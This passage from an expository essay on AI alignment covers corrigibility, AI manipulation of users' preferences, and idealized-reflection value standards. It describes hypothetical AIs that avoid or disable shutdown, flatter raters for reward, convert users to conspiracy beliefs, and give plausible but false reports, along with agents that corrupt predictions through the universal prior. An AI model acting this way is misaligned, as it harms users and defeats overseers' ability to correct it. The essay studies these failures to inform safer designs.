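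Adding an option to shut the system down doesn't help, since the faulty AI has no reason to use it. The AI treats the human's orders as information about which of its values is right, and no order can indicate that they are both wrong. If the programmers instead hard-code obedience to the shutdown instruction, the human can order the safe action, shut the system down if it disobeys, and expect to gain 0.9. But that gain disappears if the AI can avoid the states in which the human is able to shut it down. The damage comes from the AI's mistaken idea of what the standard could be, even though the standard is fixed and nobody in this game manipulates the human's preferences.

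Uninfluenceable designs can also ignore a good correction. Everitt and colleagues explain that a direct learner ignores an update it judges uninformative, and it may judge wrongly if its designer has misdescribed how people give feedback. A counterfactual agent may ignore an update that people would not have made under the default policy. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a system learning fixed human preferences will accept shutdown under certain conditions, including that the human never asks for it needlessly and that the system knows what the human has observed. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover cases where someone has noticed a problem that the system cannot see, which is when a correction would be most valuable.

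One response is to tolerate some influence. *Reward function learning* says that anything involving human feedback is generally riggable, because the AI's actions affect the feedback. It says a little rigging may be acceptable in exchange for other benefits, and recommends research on measuring and limiting it. Another response is to keep obedience separate from the standard. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) examines corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction and shutdown, in a class of problems that includes actions for shutting down and for rewriting the reward. It argues that no single reward whose total an agent maximizes can meet all five of the usual criteria for corrigibility across that class. It proposes several separate rewards in strict order of priority, with safety ahead of the task.

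Everitt and colleagues suggest combining an uninfluenceable learning process with plans made as if people would never replace that process. The agent then has no reason to resist a replacement or to provoke one. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) applies a related idea to almost any goal. The agent can refuse updates without penalty, and its reward for each action is the value it predicts the action would have if it refused them. A small bonus then makes accepting an update slightly better than refusing. In Hudson's grid, an ordinary agent on its way to a target refuses requests to shut down, or detours to disable them if it cannot refuse. With the transformed reward, the best policy is to head straight for the target and shut down if asked.

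These designs remove the agent's motive for influencing the people who correct it, which helps. But the agent can still influence their corrections, because it may change people for other reasons. Hudson's transformation is designed to favour the same actions as the original goal, except in how the agent responds to updates. If that goal is to maximize Bob's clicks, the system still has reason to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. It will then accept any correction Bob sends, but by then he will want more conspiracy theories.

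## Whose preferences, at what time, the idealization starts from

Once the feed has converted Bob, a correction from him comes too late, and idealizing his preferences may be too late as well. An AI can affect the idealized verdict without interfering with the reflection, by changing the person before the reflection starts. Evaluators therefore have to decide which version of a person to idealize, and this can be difficult even when nobody has attempted manipulation.

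Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. An evaluator could idealize the earlier or the later Alice, and the choice matters if the two would still disagree after reflection. In a second version, the assistant's training rewards it for Alice's future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied. An evaluator who starts from this Alice and gives her all the facts about nutrition may find that she already knows them and no longer minds eating badly.

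### Four selves that could do the scoring

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for scoring an AI's conduct towards someone whose state of mind changes, and four of them matter most for idealization. Let *r*(*t*, *θ*) be the score that a person in state of mind *θ* would give to what happens at step *t*. Over *H* steps, the person's state of mind changes from *θ*(0) to *θ*(*H*). Let *p*(*t*, *θ*) be the probability that the person would have been in state *θ* at step *t* if the AI had done nothing, and let *q* be the state of mind that the designer has chosen as the right one to judge by.

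| Preferences that do the scoring | Total score | What the rule rewards in Bob's case |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Σ *r*(*t*, *θ*(0)), summed over *t* | Leaving him alone, or keeping him a believer if he starts out as one |
| Final | Σ *r*(*t*, *θ*(*H*)), summed over *t* | Converting him at the first step |
| Naturally evolving | Σ *p*(*t*, *θ*) × *r*(*t*, *θ*), summed over *t* and *θ* | Leaving him alone, because he would not have become a believer without the feed |
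| Privileged | Σ *r*(*t*, *q*), summed over *t* | Whatever the singled-out Bob prefers |

Final scoring has some appeal because people often judge better in hindsight, but it is even easier to exploit than scoring by clicks. With click scoring, converting Bob is worthwhile only over three or more steps, while with final scoring one step is enough. The recommendation earns +100 from the believer it creates, and doing nothing earns +10 from the original Bob. Carroll and colleagues think final scoring resembles the standard way of training language models on human ratings, because raters judge a response after reading it. A model can then get higher ratings by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

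An idealized standard is a privileged one, but *q* can still come from different versions of the person. If *I* is the idealization procedure, a designer could idealize the person as he was at the start, *I*(*θ*(0)), as he is at the end, *I*(*θ*(*H*)), or as he would have been without the AI. Of these, only *I*(*θ*(*H*)) can let the AI change the standard during the interaction.

### When Bob starts out as a believer

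If another app has already converted Bob, scoring by his initial preferences keeps him a believer. Carroll and colleagues add that periodically updating the standard may not change this, because when the company surveys Bob again, he will still believe and will ask to remain a believer.

The naturally evolving rule does better here. In the model, Bob returns to his original self after one step without conspiracy theories. Over three steps, the believer therefore scores only the first step, and the original Bob scores the other two. The highest-scoring option is to show him one last conspiracy theory and then stop, which earns 100 + 10 + 10 = 120. But this works because Bob would have recovered by himself. If his new beliefs were going to last, the rule would preserve them, just as initial scoring does.

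Idealizing the believer might also free him from the belief, if accurate information would change his mind. There is some evidence that it can. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues in which brief conversations with an AI reduced people's deeply held conspiracy beliefs by an average of 20 per cent for at least two months. Idealized reflection would be much longer and better informed, so it might achieve more. Still, many people could remain convinced after an average reduction of that size. Conspiracy theories are also factual claims, which evidence can contradict. Evidence may be much less effective if an AI has changed what someone finds important in life.

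### The writer's curse

A standard that an AI cannot change may still reward it for turning someone against that standard. Carroll and colleagues show this with the "writer's curse", an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but he will hate being a poet if he becomes one.

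Carroll and colleagues put the poet's unhappiness at −10 per step. Suppose that the ambitious Derek scores each step of writing at +10, and that both Dereks score a step without writing at 0. Derek is still ambitious during his first step as a writer, and averse to poetry from then on.

| Conduct over ten steps | Scored by the ambitious Derek | Scored by Derek as he then is | Scored by Derek as he is at the end |
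|---|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push him to write throughout | +100 | −80 | −100 |
| Push him to write for nine steps, then stop | +90 | −70 | +90 |

If the assistant is judged by Derek's initial preferences, it should make him a poet and keep him one, and it scores higher the longer his misery lasts. If it is judged by his final preferences, the best policy is to push him to write until the last step and then let him stop. His ambition then returns in time for him to approve of the poems, so the assistant gains by influencing the preferences used to judge it.

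Idealization may not help, because more information wouldn't necessarily turn the ambitious Derek away from poetry. He already accepts that it may not make him happy. If he would still be ambitious after reflection, the assistant should do the same thing under *I*(*θ*(0)) as under his initial preferences. The assistant gains nothing from Derek's change of heart and would score just as well if he loved being a poet, so this isn't self-ratification. But it does mean that a fixed standard may not remove every reason to change people.

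The assistant is doing what Derek wanted, and people do sometimes choose a hard life for something they care about, but Derek may also have views about what becomes of him. He might welcome a push towards poetry as long as he does not come to hate it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their formalism cannot represent such preferences directly, because each self scores what the AI does and not the change from one self to another. They suggest that scoring those changes could help capture autonomy. An idealization procedure could do the same if we asked Derek about the whole course of his life, including the person he would become.

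### What doing nothing means

Judging an AI by people's naturally evolving preferences seems to avoid both Alice's problem and Bob's, because it allows for people to change but excludes changes that the AI causes. Carroll and colleagues define influence similarly. An AI influences someone if the probabilities of that person's future states of mind differ from what they would have been had the AI done nothing. The definition therefore needs a baseline that specifies what counts as doing nothing.

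The default for a recommender can't simply be an empty screen. In an example involving a choice between ordinary news and clickbait, Carroll and colleagues use what a site that ranks posts by upvotes, such as Reddit, would show. They call this default somewhat arbitrary. A different one would give Bob different natural preferences, and a company that chose its own default could keep much of its influence from being counted.

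The clickbait example also shows that, even when everyone agrees on the baseline, the naturally evolving rule can exclude an experience that would have improved users' judgement. Users who have seen only ordinary news score clickbait highly. Once they have seen it, they become disillusioned with the recommendations and score them lower. But the rule keeps using the high scores they would have given if they had never seen clickbait, so it rewards the system for serving clickbait indefinitely.

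A stricter rule would forbid the AI from altering anyone's natural development and then let people score each step as it happens. Carroll and colleagues find that, in most of their examples, only doing nothing is optimal under this rule. That might be acceptable for a feed that recommends conspiracy theories, but it makes little sense for a tutor or a therapist, whose clients come to them to change. Idealization is more promising here because it can credit a tutor with improvements the pupil would never have made alone. But it can do so only by deferring to an improved version of the person instead of the person who would have developed naturally, which reopens the question of where the improvement should start.

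### Why the scores cannot settle it

Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that will interact with either Bob or Diana, the woman on the couch. Bob and Diana have the same scores, so a rule based only on scores and how actions change them must treat the two alike. If the system should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, every such rule gets one of the two cases wrong.

A natural objection is that the model is incomplete, and that a full description would distinguish a conspiracy feed from exercise. Carroll and colleagues accept that this is part of the explanation, but they reply that it would be very hard to learn everything relevant from people and include it in the scores, and that designers cannot write a special rule for each case. A social media feed affects its users' hobbies, travel plans and politics, and each could raise the question of which self to trust.

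They also limit most of their analysis to states of mind that the AI could actually bring about, which may not include being ideally informed. A designer can still add an ideally informed person as the privileged judge *q*, and the formula works the same way whether or not anyone could reach that state. But the formula doesn't determine whom to add. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly criticizes expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, for not specifying which preferences are acceptable.

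Drawing on psychological research, Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of someone's identity, and abstract values. The scores leave out this distinction. Tired Diana may want to stay on the couch and, at the same moment, be committed to keeping fit. If so, an evaluator can side with the trainer because of what she already cares about, without relying on the enthusiasm the nudge produces. The original Bob may have no comparable commitment that favours conspiracy theories. This difference is a better reason for treating Diana and Bob differently than their scores are, although Kanwal and Tran caution that it is unclear which layer should prevail when they conflict.

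### Values that survive reflection because someone implanted them

The scores also leave out how each self came about. Many people would give Bob's enthusiasm less weight simply because the feed produced it. Philosophers of autonomy, who study what makes a person's values and choices their own, have long disagreed about whether this kind of history matters.

Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) gives an influential account of free will that does not depend on a person's history. On this account, people act of their own free will when the desires that move them are the ones they want to be moved by. An unwilling addict takes a drug but wishes that the craving did not move him, so he does not act of his own free will. Yudkowsky's clause about "the people we wished we were" relies on a similar idea. But a manipulator can implant the wish along with the desire.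 A feed that did both would leave Bob fond of conspiracy theories and proud to be a man who sees through official lies. Frankfurt accepted this consequence, and held in later work that how people come to identify with their desires is irrelevant to whether they act freely.

Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) gives a counterexample. Ann is a philosopher who works hard because she values her work above everything else, and she developed these values herself. Beth is just as talented but has wider interests, so her dean hires brainwashers who secretly give her Ann's values. Beth now endorses these values when she reflects. Mele concludes that Ann holds them autonomously and Beth does not.

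This is a serious problem for any idealization that uses only a person's present psychology. If Ann and Beth now have the same outlook, and the procedure gives them the same facts and the same time to think, it has to reach the same verdict for both. If it preserves Ann's values, it will also preserve the values that brainwashing gave Beth. Making Beth more consistent may even complete the brainwashing, because any old interests that survived will conflict with her new priorities, and the easiest way to remove the conflict is to remove those interests.

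The procedure could include telling Beth about the brainwashers. She might be outraged, but she would judge the news by her current values, and someone who cares about work above everything else might be grateful.

John Christman's "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991) defines autonomy partly by how a person came to have her desires. Roughly, a desire is her own if she did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Her reflection must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception and of influences that inhibit self-reflection. Beth's new values are not her own if she would have resisted the brainwashing. But if an evaluator asks her afterwards, she may sincerely say that she would not have resisted. The conditions on reflection are supposed to exclude such answers, but to apply them, the evaluator has to recognize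 that Beth's reflection is flawed even though she reasons well from her new values.

Mele looks instead at how a person acquired their values. On his view, Beth lacks autonomy because the brainwashers bypassed her capacities for controlling her own mental life and gave her values that she cannot practically shed. This account fits overnight brainwashing better than it fits a conspiracy feed. Bob watched each video, thought about it and found it convincing, so the feed may have engaged his capacities rather than bypassed them. A theory of autonomy also cannot reject every value that came from outside, since Bob's original dislike of conspiracy theories probably came from his parents, his teachers and what he happened to read.

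Neither theory gives engineers a test they could apply directly. But the case of Ann and Beth shows that an idealization procedure should take a person's history as an input and discount attitudes that arose through illegitimate influence. For a recommender, most of that history is in the company's logs, so outside evaluators would need secure access to them.

### Going back to the person before the AI

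A simpler way to discount an AI's influence is to start from people as they were before it acted. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) proposes a utility function that takes three different histories as inputs, to prevent an AI from corrupting the source of its rewards. Because the histories are separate, the function can, at least in principle, use people's values from one period to evaluate what happens in another.

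Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance) uses causal order to identify the user. The AI would look for its precursors, the agents who could have prevented it from running. It would then work out which of them is the user, infer that user's values and act on them. *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled* (Soto, 2022) restates the proposal in more common alignment terms. Kosoy's overview, *the learning theoretic agenda status 2023* (2023), renames it "Physicalist Superimitation" and describes it as a hypothesized protocol.

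The AI cannot create a new precursor after it starts running, which makes it harder for it to choose who judges it. But identifying the right person does not settle when her values should be measured. If the AI infers them from what she does a year later, it may pick up preferences that it gave her. The protection is complete only if the AI uses the values she had before it could affect her.

More than a billion people now use AI, which makes that moment hard to find. Suppose a company takes it to be the release of each new version. The first version converts Bob in March. In April the company releases a second version and records his preferences again. The second version starts with a believer, so it earns +300 over three steps for keeping him one. Neither version has changed the standard that applies to it, yet the company now has Bob's approval for the result of its own influence. To prevent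 this, an evaluator would have to keep the same starting point across versions, and probably across different companies' products.

Starting from the preferences people had before any exposure to AI raises different problems. Recommender systems shaped what people watched long before chatbots were available, and a child who grows up with an AI tutor has no adult preferences from before AI. Older people do, but their preferences from ten years ago may not cover AI companions or software that acts on their behalf. Idealization can supply the facts they lacked, but it is much less clear that it can supply the attitudes they would have formed by living with these technologies.

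People who avoid AI also talk to people who use it. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomized experiment before the 2018 US election in which people who deactivated Facebook followed the news less, became less politically polarized and reported greater well-being. Researchers can therefore measure some of what a platform does to its users, and a company could do the same by withholding a new system from a random group. But those who left Facebook still lived among people who used it, so the experiment is much better at estimating what one person would be like without the platform than what everyone would be like if it had never existed.

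### Preferences that form in interaction

Kanwal and Tran would object to the search for a person whose preferences are untouched. They think people construct their preferences by acting, using tools and dealing with others, and that even choosing between two things can change how much a person likes each one. A person's preferences before using an AI tutor also came from interactions, with other teachers and tools, so it is hard to see why an evaluator should favor them just because they came first.

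This objection is strong when people start with weak or uncertain preferences, as someone trying an AI companion for the first time might. Kanwal and Tran report that choosing changes preferences most often in such cases. The objection is weaker in Bob's case because he began with a firm dislike of conspiracy theories. He acquired that dislike from other people, but that doesn't entitle a recommender to replace it. An evaluator can accept that all preferences come from interaction and still refuse to judge an AI by preferences that its own interactions produced.

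Kanwal and Tran's own proposal also needs a starting point. They want to limit how far an AI may shift people's preferences, and they measure the shift at each step as

*d*(*E*[*θ*(*t*) under *π*], *E*[*θ*(*t*) under *π*₀]),

where *π* is what the AI does, *π*₀ is a baseline policy, *E* is the expected state of a person's preferences and *d* is a measure of distance. One limit applies to the shift at any single step and another to the total. The baseline need not be the absence of AI. For an AI tutor, they suggest that it could be a human tutor.

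This is an improvement because it replaces the baseline of a pupil nobody has influenced, who doesn't exist, with a kind of influence that people already understand and broadly accept. But somebody still has to choose the human tutor, and Kanwal and Tran say the right baseline depends on culture and context. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing course involves addiction, discrimination or violence. Because the formula compares expected preferences, it can miss influence that cancels out on average, just as an audit of overall preferences can.

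*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* draws on a different compromise from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that people whose values change should choose by a weighted combination of their past, present and expected future values. An AI judged by this rule can sometimes still gain by changing a person's preferences. Suppose the original Bob's preferences get weight *w* and the final Bob's get the rest. Over three steps, converting him scores −300*w* + 300(1 − *w*), and leaving him alone scores 30, so conversion wins if *w* is below 0.45. Pettigrew's proposal may be sensible for a person planning her own life, but the case is very different for an AI that can choose which future self gets the remaining weight.

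### A society whose values are moving

The same study examines what happens when everyone has an AI assistant that learns its user's values and also pulls the user towards what it has learned. It is a mathematical model with simulations, typically of 1,000 pairs of users and assistants, and it uses no data on how people's values actually change. In its simplest form, a user's values *V* respond to the assistant's picture of them, *M*, and to the values *E* that best suit current social conditions:

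change in *V* = *α*(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

change in *M* = *λ*(*V* − *M*)

Here *α* is the strength of the assistant's pull, *w* is now the rate at which the user learns from society, and *λ* is the rate at which the assistant updates its picture. If *E* moves at a steady speed *v*, the user ends up trailing behind it by

(*v*/*w*) × (1 + *α*/*λ*).

Without the assistant's pull, the lag would be *v*/*w*. At the study's default settings, *α* = *λ* = 0.1, the assistant doubles the lag. This happens because *M* is an average of what the user used to value, and it serves no goal of the assistant's own.

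The distance between the user and the assistant's picture settles at *v*/*λ*, which does not depend on *α*. An evaluator who checked only whether each assistant matched its user would therefore find the same small mismatch whether the assistant held the user back slightly or a great deal. The study describes a related "trust trap", in which people keep using an assistant that agrees with them even as both fall out of step with their surroundings. In one simulation, a sudden large change in social conditions hit two populations. The one with a weak pull (*α* = 0.1) recovered quickly, while the one with a strong pull (*α* = 0.5) stayed badly adapted and kept using its assistants heavily.

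These equations also suggest what permanent anchoring would do. If designers froze *M* at the user's pre-AI values, the user would eventually follow only a fraction *w*/(*α* + *w*) of society's movement, which is one third at the study's default value of *w* = 0.05. This result applies only if the assistant pulls people towards their old values. Evaluators can judge an AI by someone's earlier values without having it do this, but scoring by initial preferences can give it an incentive to, as when Bob starts out as a believer.

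The model also assumes that *E* represents the values people would do best to hold, so falling behind *E* counts as a loss. But if a manipulative feed were driving the change in social norms, a slow response could protect people. The study notes that resisting social change is sometimes morally necessary. In one extension, institutions respond to what people already value, so assistants that slow their users' learning also slow *E*. If institutions respond at the same rate as people learn, *E* moves at half its independent speed without the assistants' pull, and at a third of its independent speed with the default pull. An evaluator who compared people's values with the norms around them would then underestimate how far AI had held both back.

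The study's remedy is to weaken an assistant's pull when its user is far from *E* and to make the assistant update its picture faster. This works in the simulations, where the programmers know *E*. A real assistant would need an estimate of which values suit present conditions, and if it made that estimate itself, it would be helping to decide which changes in its users count as progress.

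## Placing the reflection in a hypothetical world

Several proposals define the standard by what a person would conclude after reflecting in a hypothetical world, because an AI cannot interfere with reflection that never takes place. The recommender can still show videos to the actual Bob, but the verdict that counts is that of a hypothetical Bob, whom it cannot influence. As with the envelope that would have existed if nobody had switched the AI on, the AI can try to work out this verdict but cannot change it.

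### A mathematical person with time to think

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for giving an AI a way to find out what to value instead of a list of values. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano turned this idea into a precise definition. He claimed that, to his knowledge, it was the first precise goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

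The definition starts with a model of one person. Because nobody knows how to write down a human mind, researchers collect high-resolution recordings of a real person, and the model is the simplest mathematical system that would match them. According to *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, this virtual person then gets a large amount of computing power and the ability to copy himself. He deliberates for a very long time, perhaps centuries, and then reports a utility function, which is a rule for scoring possible outcomes. The AI's goal is to maximize that function.

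Nobody has to run any of this. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, an essay critical of the proposal, compares it to defining a number as "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", which is easy to state and very hard to compute. The AI receives the recordings and the definition, and has to estimate what the deliberation would produce. *Indirect decision theory* gives a compact formula for a standard of this kind:

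*U*(*w*) = the score that a person, acting as judge, would give *w*, a possible world, after reflecting under ideal conditions.

The AI looks for the action that maximizes the expected value of *U*(*w*). Its actions affect *w*, the world that the judge scores, but not the judge. If the AI converted the real Bob, the judge would disapprove of that too.

The AI can still learn about the judge by watching or questioning real people, but deceiving them would only make its evidence less reliable. *Superintelligence 21* gives the example of an owner who calls some of an AI's actions "friendly". An AI that treats the word as a clue to something hidden gains nothing by tricking the owner into saying it.

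### A different question in the same room

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) uses a stretch of real history instead of an artificial world. Someone receives a file containing a question, works on it for a set period, and saves the answer to a file. The AI's goal depends on what the answer would have been if the question had been different, such as what a powerful AI should aim for. One answer could also supply the next question, so that many short intervals add up to a long reflection.

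Leake and Persson set out the proposal mathematically in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*. An earlier post, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, describes its central operation, which splits a world into one piece of data and everything else. The operation also provides a way to extract the corresponding data from any other world and replace it with different data. The AI can then consider the same person in the same room with a new question on the disk. If the interval ends before anyone starts the AI, the AI cannot reach the person who answers.

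### A chain of successors

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, is mainly about getting an AI to tell people what it knows, such as whether a diamond is still in a vault when someone may have tampered with the cameras. It also sketches how people could define a utility function if they solved that problem.

People cannot rely on asking the AI how good an action's consequences would be, because the report aims only to get honest answers to clear factual questions. The definition therefore starts with a person who uses the AI's answers to evaluate what might happen to her over the next 24 hours, and to choose whom she would trust with later decisions. By default she chooses herself in the near future, but she may choose someone else if she is about to die or thinks another person would decide more wisely. Her successor then chooses another, and after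 many steps the chain reaches people who understand enough to judge the distant future. Their opinions define what the AI should aim for.

These successors live in possible futures the AI is considering, most of which will never happen. The AI doesn't benefit from manipulation because the values come from the successors people would choose, not from whoever exists after the AI acts. Suppose a feed converts Bob on Tuesday in one possible future. Monday's Bob can learn this from the AI's honest answers and delegate to a Tuesday Bob from a different future.

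| Design | What the AI is given | What it must predict | What blocks its influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's 2012 definition | Recordings of a person and a description of the simulated setting | The utility function the person would report | The person and the setting exist only as mathematics |
| QACI | A real question, a real answer and a rule for changing the question | The answer to the new question | The real interval is over, and the altered one never happens |
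| The latent-knowledge definition | A starting person and a rule for choosing successors | Whom each person would choose, and what the last ones would want | Making a real person easier to please does not change whom people would choose |

The latent-knowledge definition requires less exotic predictions than the 2012 version. Its successors should closely resemble the people the AI will actually deal with, whereas a man alone with a giant computer might reach conclusions that no ordinary person would. But the chain may pass through futures that the AI considers very unlikely, where it may be poor at predicting people.

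### Picking out the wrong person

All these barriers protect whichever person the definition picks out, even the wrong one. Yudkowsky notes that calling a procedure an extrapolation of volition does not make it one. For example, a procedure could replace Fred with an imagined potted plant and treat the waving of its leaves as his wishes.

In Christiano's design, the simplest system that matches the recordings might not be the person who made them. Enough data should quickly rule out slightly wrong simulations of that person, because a brain is so delicate that small errors should soon lead to bad predictions. But the recordings cover only ordinary life, so two models could agree on every recorded hour and still behave differently after a century of solitary thought.

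QACI has a similar difficulty, which *the qaci alignment plan table of contents* lists as the "blob location problem". The *rough sketch* states that in arbitrary other worlds, the extraction rule would return garbage the immense majority of the time. The hope is that the cases where the rule finds both the question and the answer will outweigh the noise. That would work if the garbage were not biased towards any particular answer, but a consistent bias could decide the AI's goal.

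The definition can also pick out the right person in the wrong condition. If researchers record Bob after another app has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, the AI can no longer influence the standard, but the standard will be an idealized version of a conspiracy theorist's preferences. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* adds that somebody must choose whose brain to model, at what point in life, in what surroundings and for how long. Even hunger is a hard case, because it makes people less charitable and less sharp, yet the capacity to suffer from it may be part of what makes them care about others.

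The deliberator may not notice such mistakes. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* observes that many proposals judge whether a process has finished by the process's own standards, so an error in the set-up can lead to false convergence. For example, a person who went slightly mad in the simulation might be entirely satisfied with his conclusions.

### Deliberators who build an AI

Christiano's virtual person has enough computing power to build an AI, and good reasons to do so, since it could organize his copies, find mistakes and answer scientific questions. But this inner AI could also shape his values as effectively as the feed shaped Bob's. The outer AI's lack of access doesn't prevent this, because he would have built the inner AI himself.

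A simple precaution is to prevent the deliberator from receiving messages from the outer AI or running a copy of it. This reverses the usual AI box, since the box now keeps the AI out. But someone writing a goal for an AI will want to know what the AI would do with it, and the obvious way to find out is to simulate the AI.

Some versions of the design make this hard to avoid. The deliberator might output a single number for the AI to maximize, instead of a function that scores worlds. For that number to depend on what happens in the real world, the deliberator's calculation has to include a model of the real world, and therefore of the AI. He might then study the AI's plans and find some of them very persuasive.

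One defence is that the deliberators can recognize any danger their designers can, and have far longer to think about it. They could decide to build no AI until they understood how to do so safely. This is reasonable, but it assumes that they stay as careful as their designers. Isolation or social pressure among the copies might distort their judgement before then. Designers who foresee such failures have a reason not to treat the deliberators' conclusions as correct by definition.

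### An answer nobody can check

In each design, the AI must work out for itself the verdict that determines how it should act. If it sincerely pursues the defined goal, it has good reason to estimate that verdict accurately. But developers have to produce such an AI by training, and nobody can run centuries of hypothetical reflection to check its answers.

Commenters on *Superintelligence 21* disagree about a simpler version of this problem. One argues that an AI trained on examples people have called "friendly" may learn to make people say the word, since this fits the examples as well as being friendly does. Another replies that an AI won't make this mistake if it treats the word as evidence of something else. The reply describes the AI people would want, but it doesn't explain how training would produce that AI rather than one that just tries to get people to say "friendly".

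*Eliciting latent knowledge* examines the same ambiguity inside a neural network. One neuron might represent the presence of a diamond in the vault, and another a human's belief that the diamond is there. In simple cases, researchers may be able to tell the two apart by their connections. In hard cases, the network's workings relate to human concepts in such complicated ways that the part trained to answer questions could invent the structure researchers are looking for. Ward, Rapoport and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem with diagrams of causes and effects, and note that honesty may be hardest to secure when the questions concern things hidden from the people asking.

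A recommender trained on evaluators' ratings could likewise learn to predict what the evaluators think Bob would conclude, rather than what he would actually conclude. It might then report that Bob, on reflection, would have enjoyed the conspiracy theories, and learn to make this sound plausible. The latent-knowledge definition doesn't avoid this problem, because it assumes that the honest answers needed to solve it are already available.

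Yudkowsky wants a young AI to stop when extrapolation becomes too unpredictable or contradictory. It should leave the question open and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down. This is much better than a confident guess, but the programmers depend on the AI to recognize and report its own uncertainty, and a system trained to sound convincing may fail to do either.

Christiano later described a less ambitious alternative. In his example, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly a human overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Hugh usually doesn't consider the actions at length, so this standard is hypothetical too. But he could sometimes spend a week evaluating an action and compare his rating with Arthur's estimate, whereas nobody can carry out centuries of reflection to check a prediction of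 its outcome.

### Influence without contact

Agents that cannot touch a hypothetical person may still affect what he concludes, or what others predict he would conclude. The best-known version of this worry concerns the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, a mathematical rule for making predictions that favours simple explanations. It gives a sequence of data *x* the weight

*P*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−*ℓ*(*p*)), summed over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*,

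where *ℓ*(*p*) is the length of the program in bits. Each additional bit halves a program's weight. No computer can evaluate this sum exactly, but it is a natural way to make "the simplest system that matches the recordings" precise.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers a use of this rule that closely resembles Christiano's design. A person will spend a year thinking in a sealed room, and others use the universal prior to predict now what the person will say at the end. As *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains, some programs in the sum simulate whole universes, which can take very few bits. For example, Conway's Game of Life produces rich behaviour from a few simple rules. Some of these universes may contain intelligent agents who realize that people elsewhere base important decisions on the universal prior. These agents could make their universe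 output the correct data at first, and then a false prediction that serves their purposes.

*Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* quotes Christiano's description of how the agents might do this. They would find outputs they could influence with few resources and build the machinery to control them. They would then imagine many civilizations that use the universal prior and concentrate on those whose predictions they most wanted to corrupt.

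Whether this works depends on the lengths of the programs. Suppose an honest program needs 500 bits to describe our universe and locate the right person in it, and a manipulative one needs 490. The manipulative program then gets 2^10, or 1,024, times as much weight. The *response* argues that manipulative programs do not make up most of the prior. Agents inside a simulated universe cannot see which part of it produces the output, so they may waste most of their effort on the wrong parts. Christiano's argument requires only that agents succeed in a tiny fraction of such universes, as long as this is more than the fraction that would produce the right data by accident. Nobody knows the relevant lengths, so the dispute remains open.

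The objection is serious for a definition that literally selects a person by simplicity. It carries less weight against an AI that estimates people's reflections in some other way, since that AI might never use anything like the universal prior. The AI could also ignore the possibility that it is in a simulation, although excluding every such hypothesis may be difficult.

Threats are another possible route. *an argument against indirect normativity* reports an objection that Christiano agreed was serious, but withholds the details because they involve "basilisks", a topic its forum had banned. The term comes from a thought experiment about an AI that threatens people who think about it. One commenter describes the broader danger as blackmail by remote agents, and says that nobody yet knew how to make an AI robust against it. The commenter adds that the problem affects many kinds of AI, not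 just those that use hypothetical reflection. Another commenter doubts that blackmail is distinct from very unfair bargaining, and suggests that the deliberators refuse to bargain until they understand it better.

The AI being judged might have similar influence without threatening anyone. Suppose the deliberators can predict that it would pursue a strict goal badly and a lenient one well. They may write the lenient goal for that reason. The AI's actions have no causal effect on this decision, but the decision depends on a prediction of the AI's policy. The proof that an uninfluenceable standard gives no policy an advantage assumed that the rule linking worlds to reward functions is the same for every policy. That assumption may fail if the hypothetical world contains a prediction of the AI.

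### The recursion in CEV

CEV has a more direct version of this dependence. Yudkowsky wanted it to predict whether anything people do now threatens what they will later value. But he acknowledges that its output would be "one of the major forces shaping the future". He was still working out how to order the calculation to avoid an infinite recursion.

One can write the problem as an equation. Let *V* be the verdict, *F*(*V*) the future that results when the AI acts on it, and *E* the procedure that extrapolates people's wishes from a future. The verdict then has to satisfy

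*V* = *E*(*F*(*V*)).

When what a person wants depends on what the AI does, there may be no prediction of his wants that stays true once the AI acts on it. Yudkowsky's example of a muddled volition was someone who would not want a banana if he got one, but would complain if he didn't. If the AI predicts that he wants the banana and gives it to him, the prediction becomes false, and the same happens if it predicts that he doesn't want the banana and withholds it.

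It is more worrying if the equation has several solutions. Suppose that people who grow up with the conspiracy feed come to endorse it on reflection, and people who grow up without it do not. Either verdict on the feed would then create a society that agrees with that verdict, so both are consistent. An AI that can choose between them can bring about a future in which people endorse whichever one it chose.

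A designer can break the loop by extrapolating people from a future in which the AI does nothing and asking them to judge futures in which it acts. The formula for *U*(*w*) has this structure because it separates the judge from the world being judged. But Yudkowsky relies on foresight about the AI's own effects as a safeguard. If people would predictably scream later, the rules change now. Judges from a future without the AI can take this into account only if someone tells them about the screaming and they understand it without having lived through what caused it.

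### What the hypothetical person does not know

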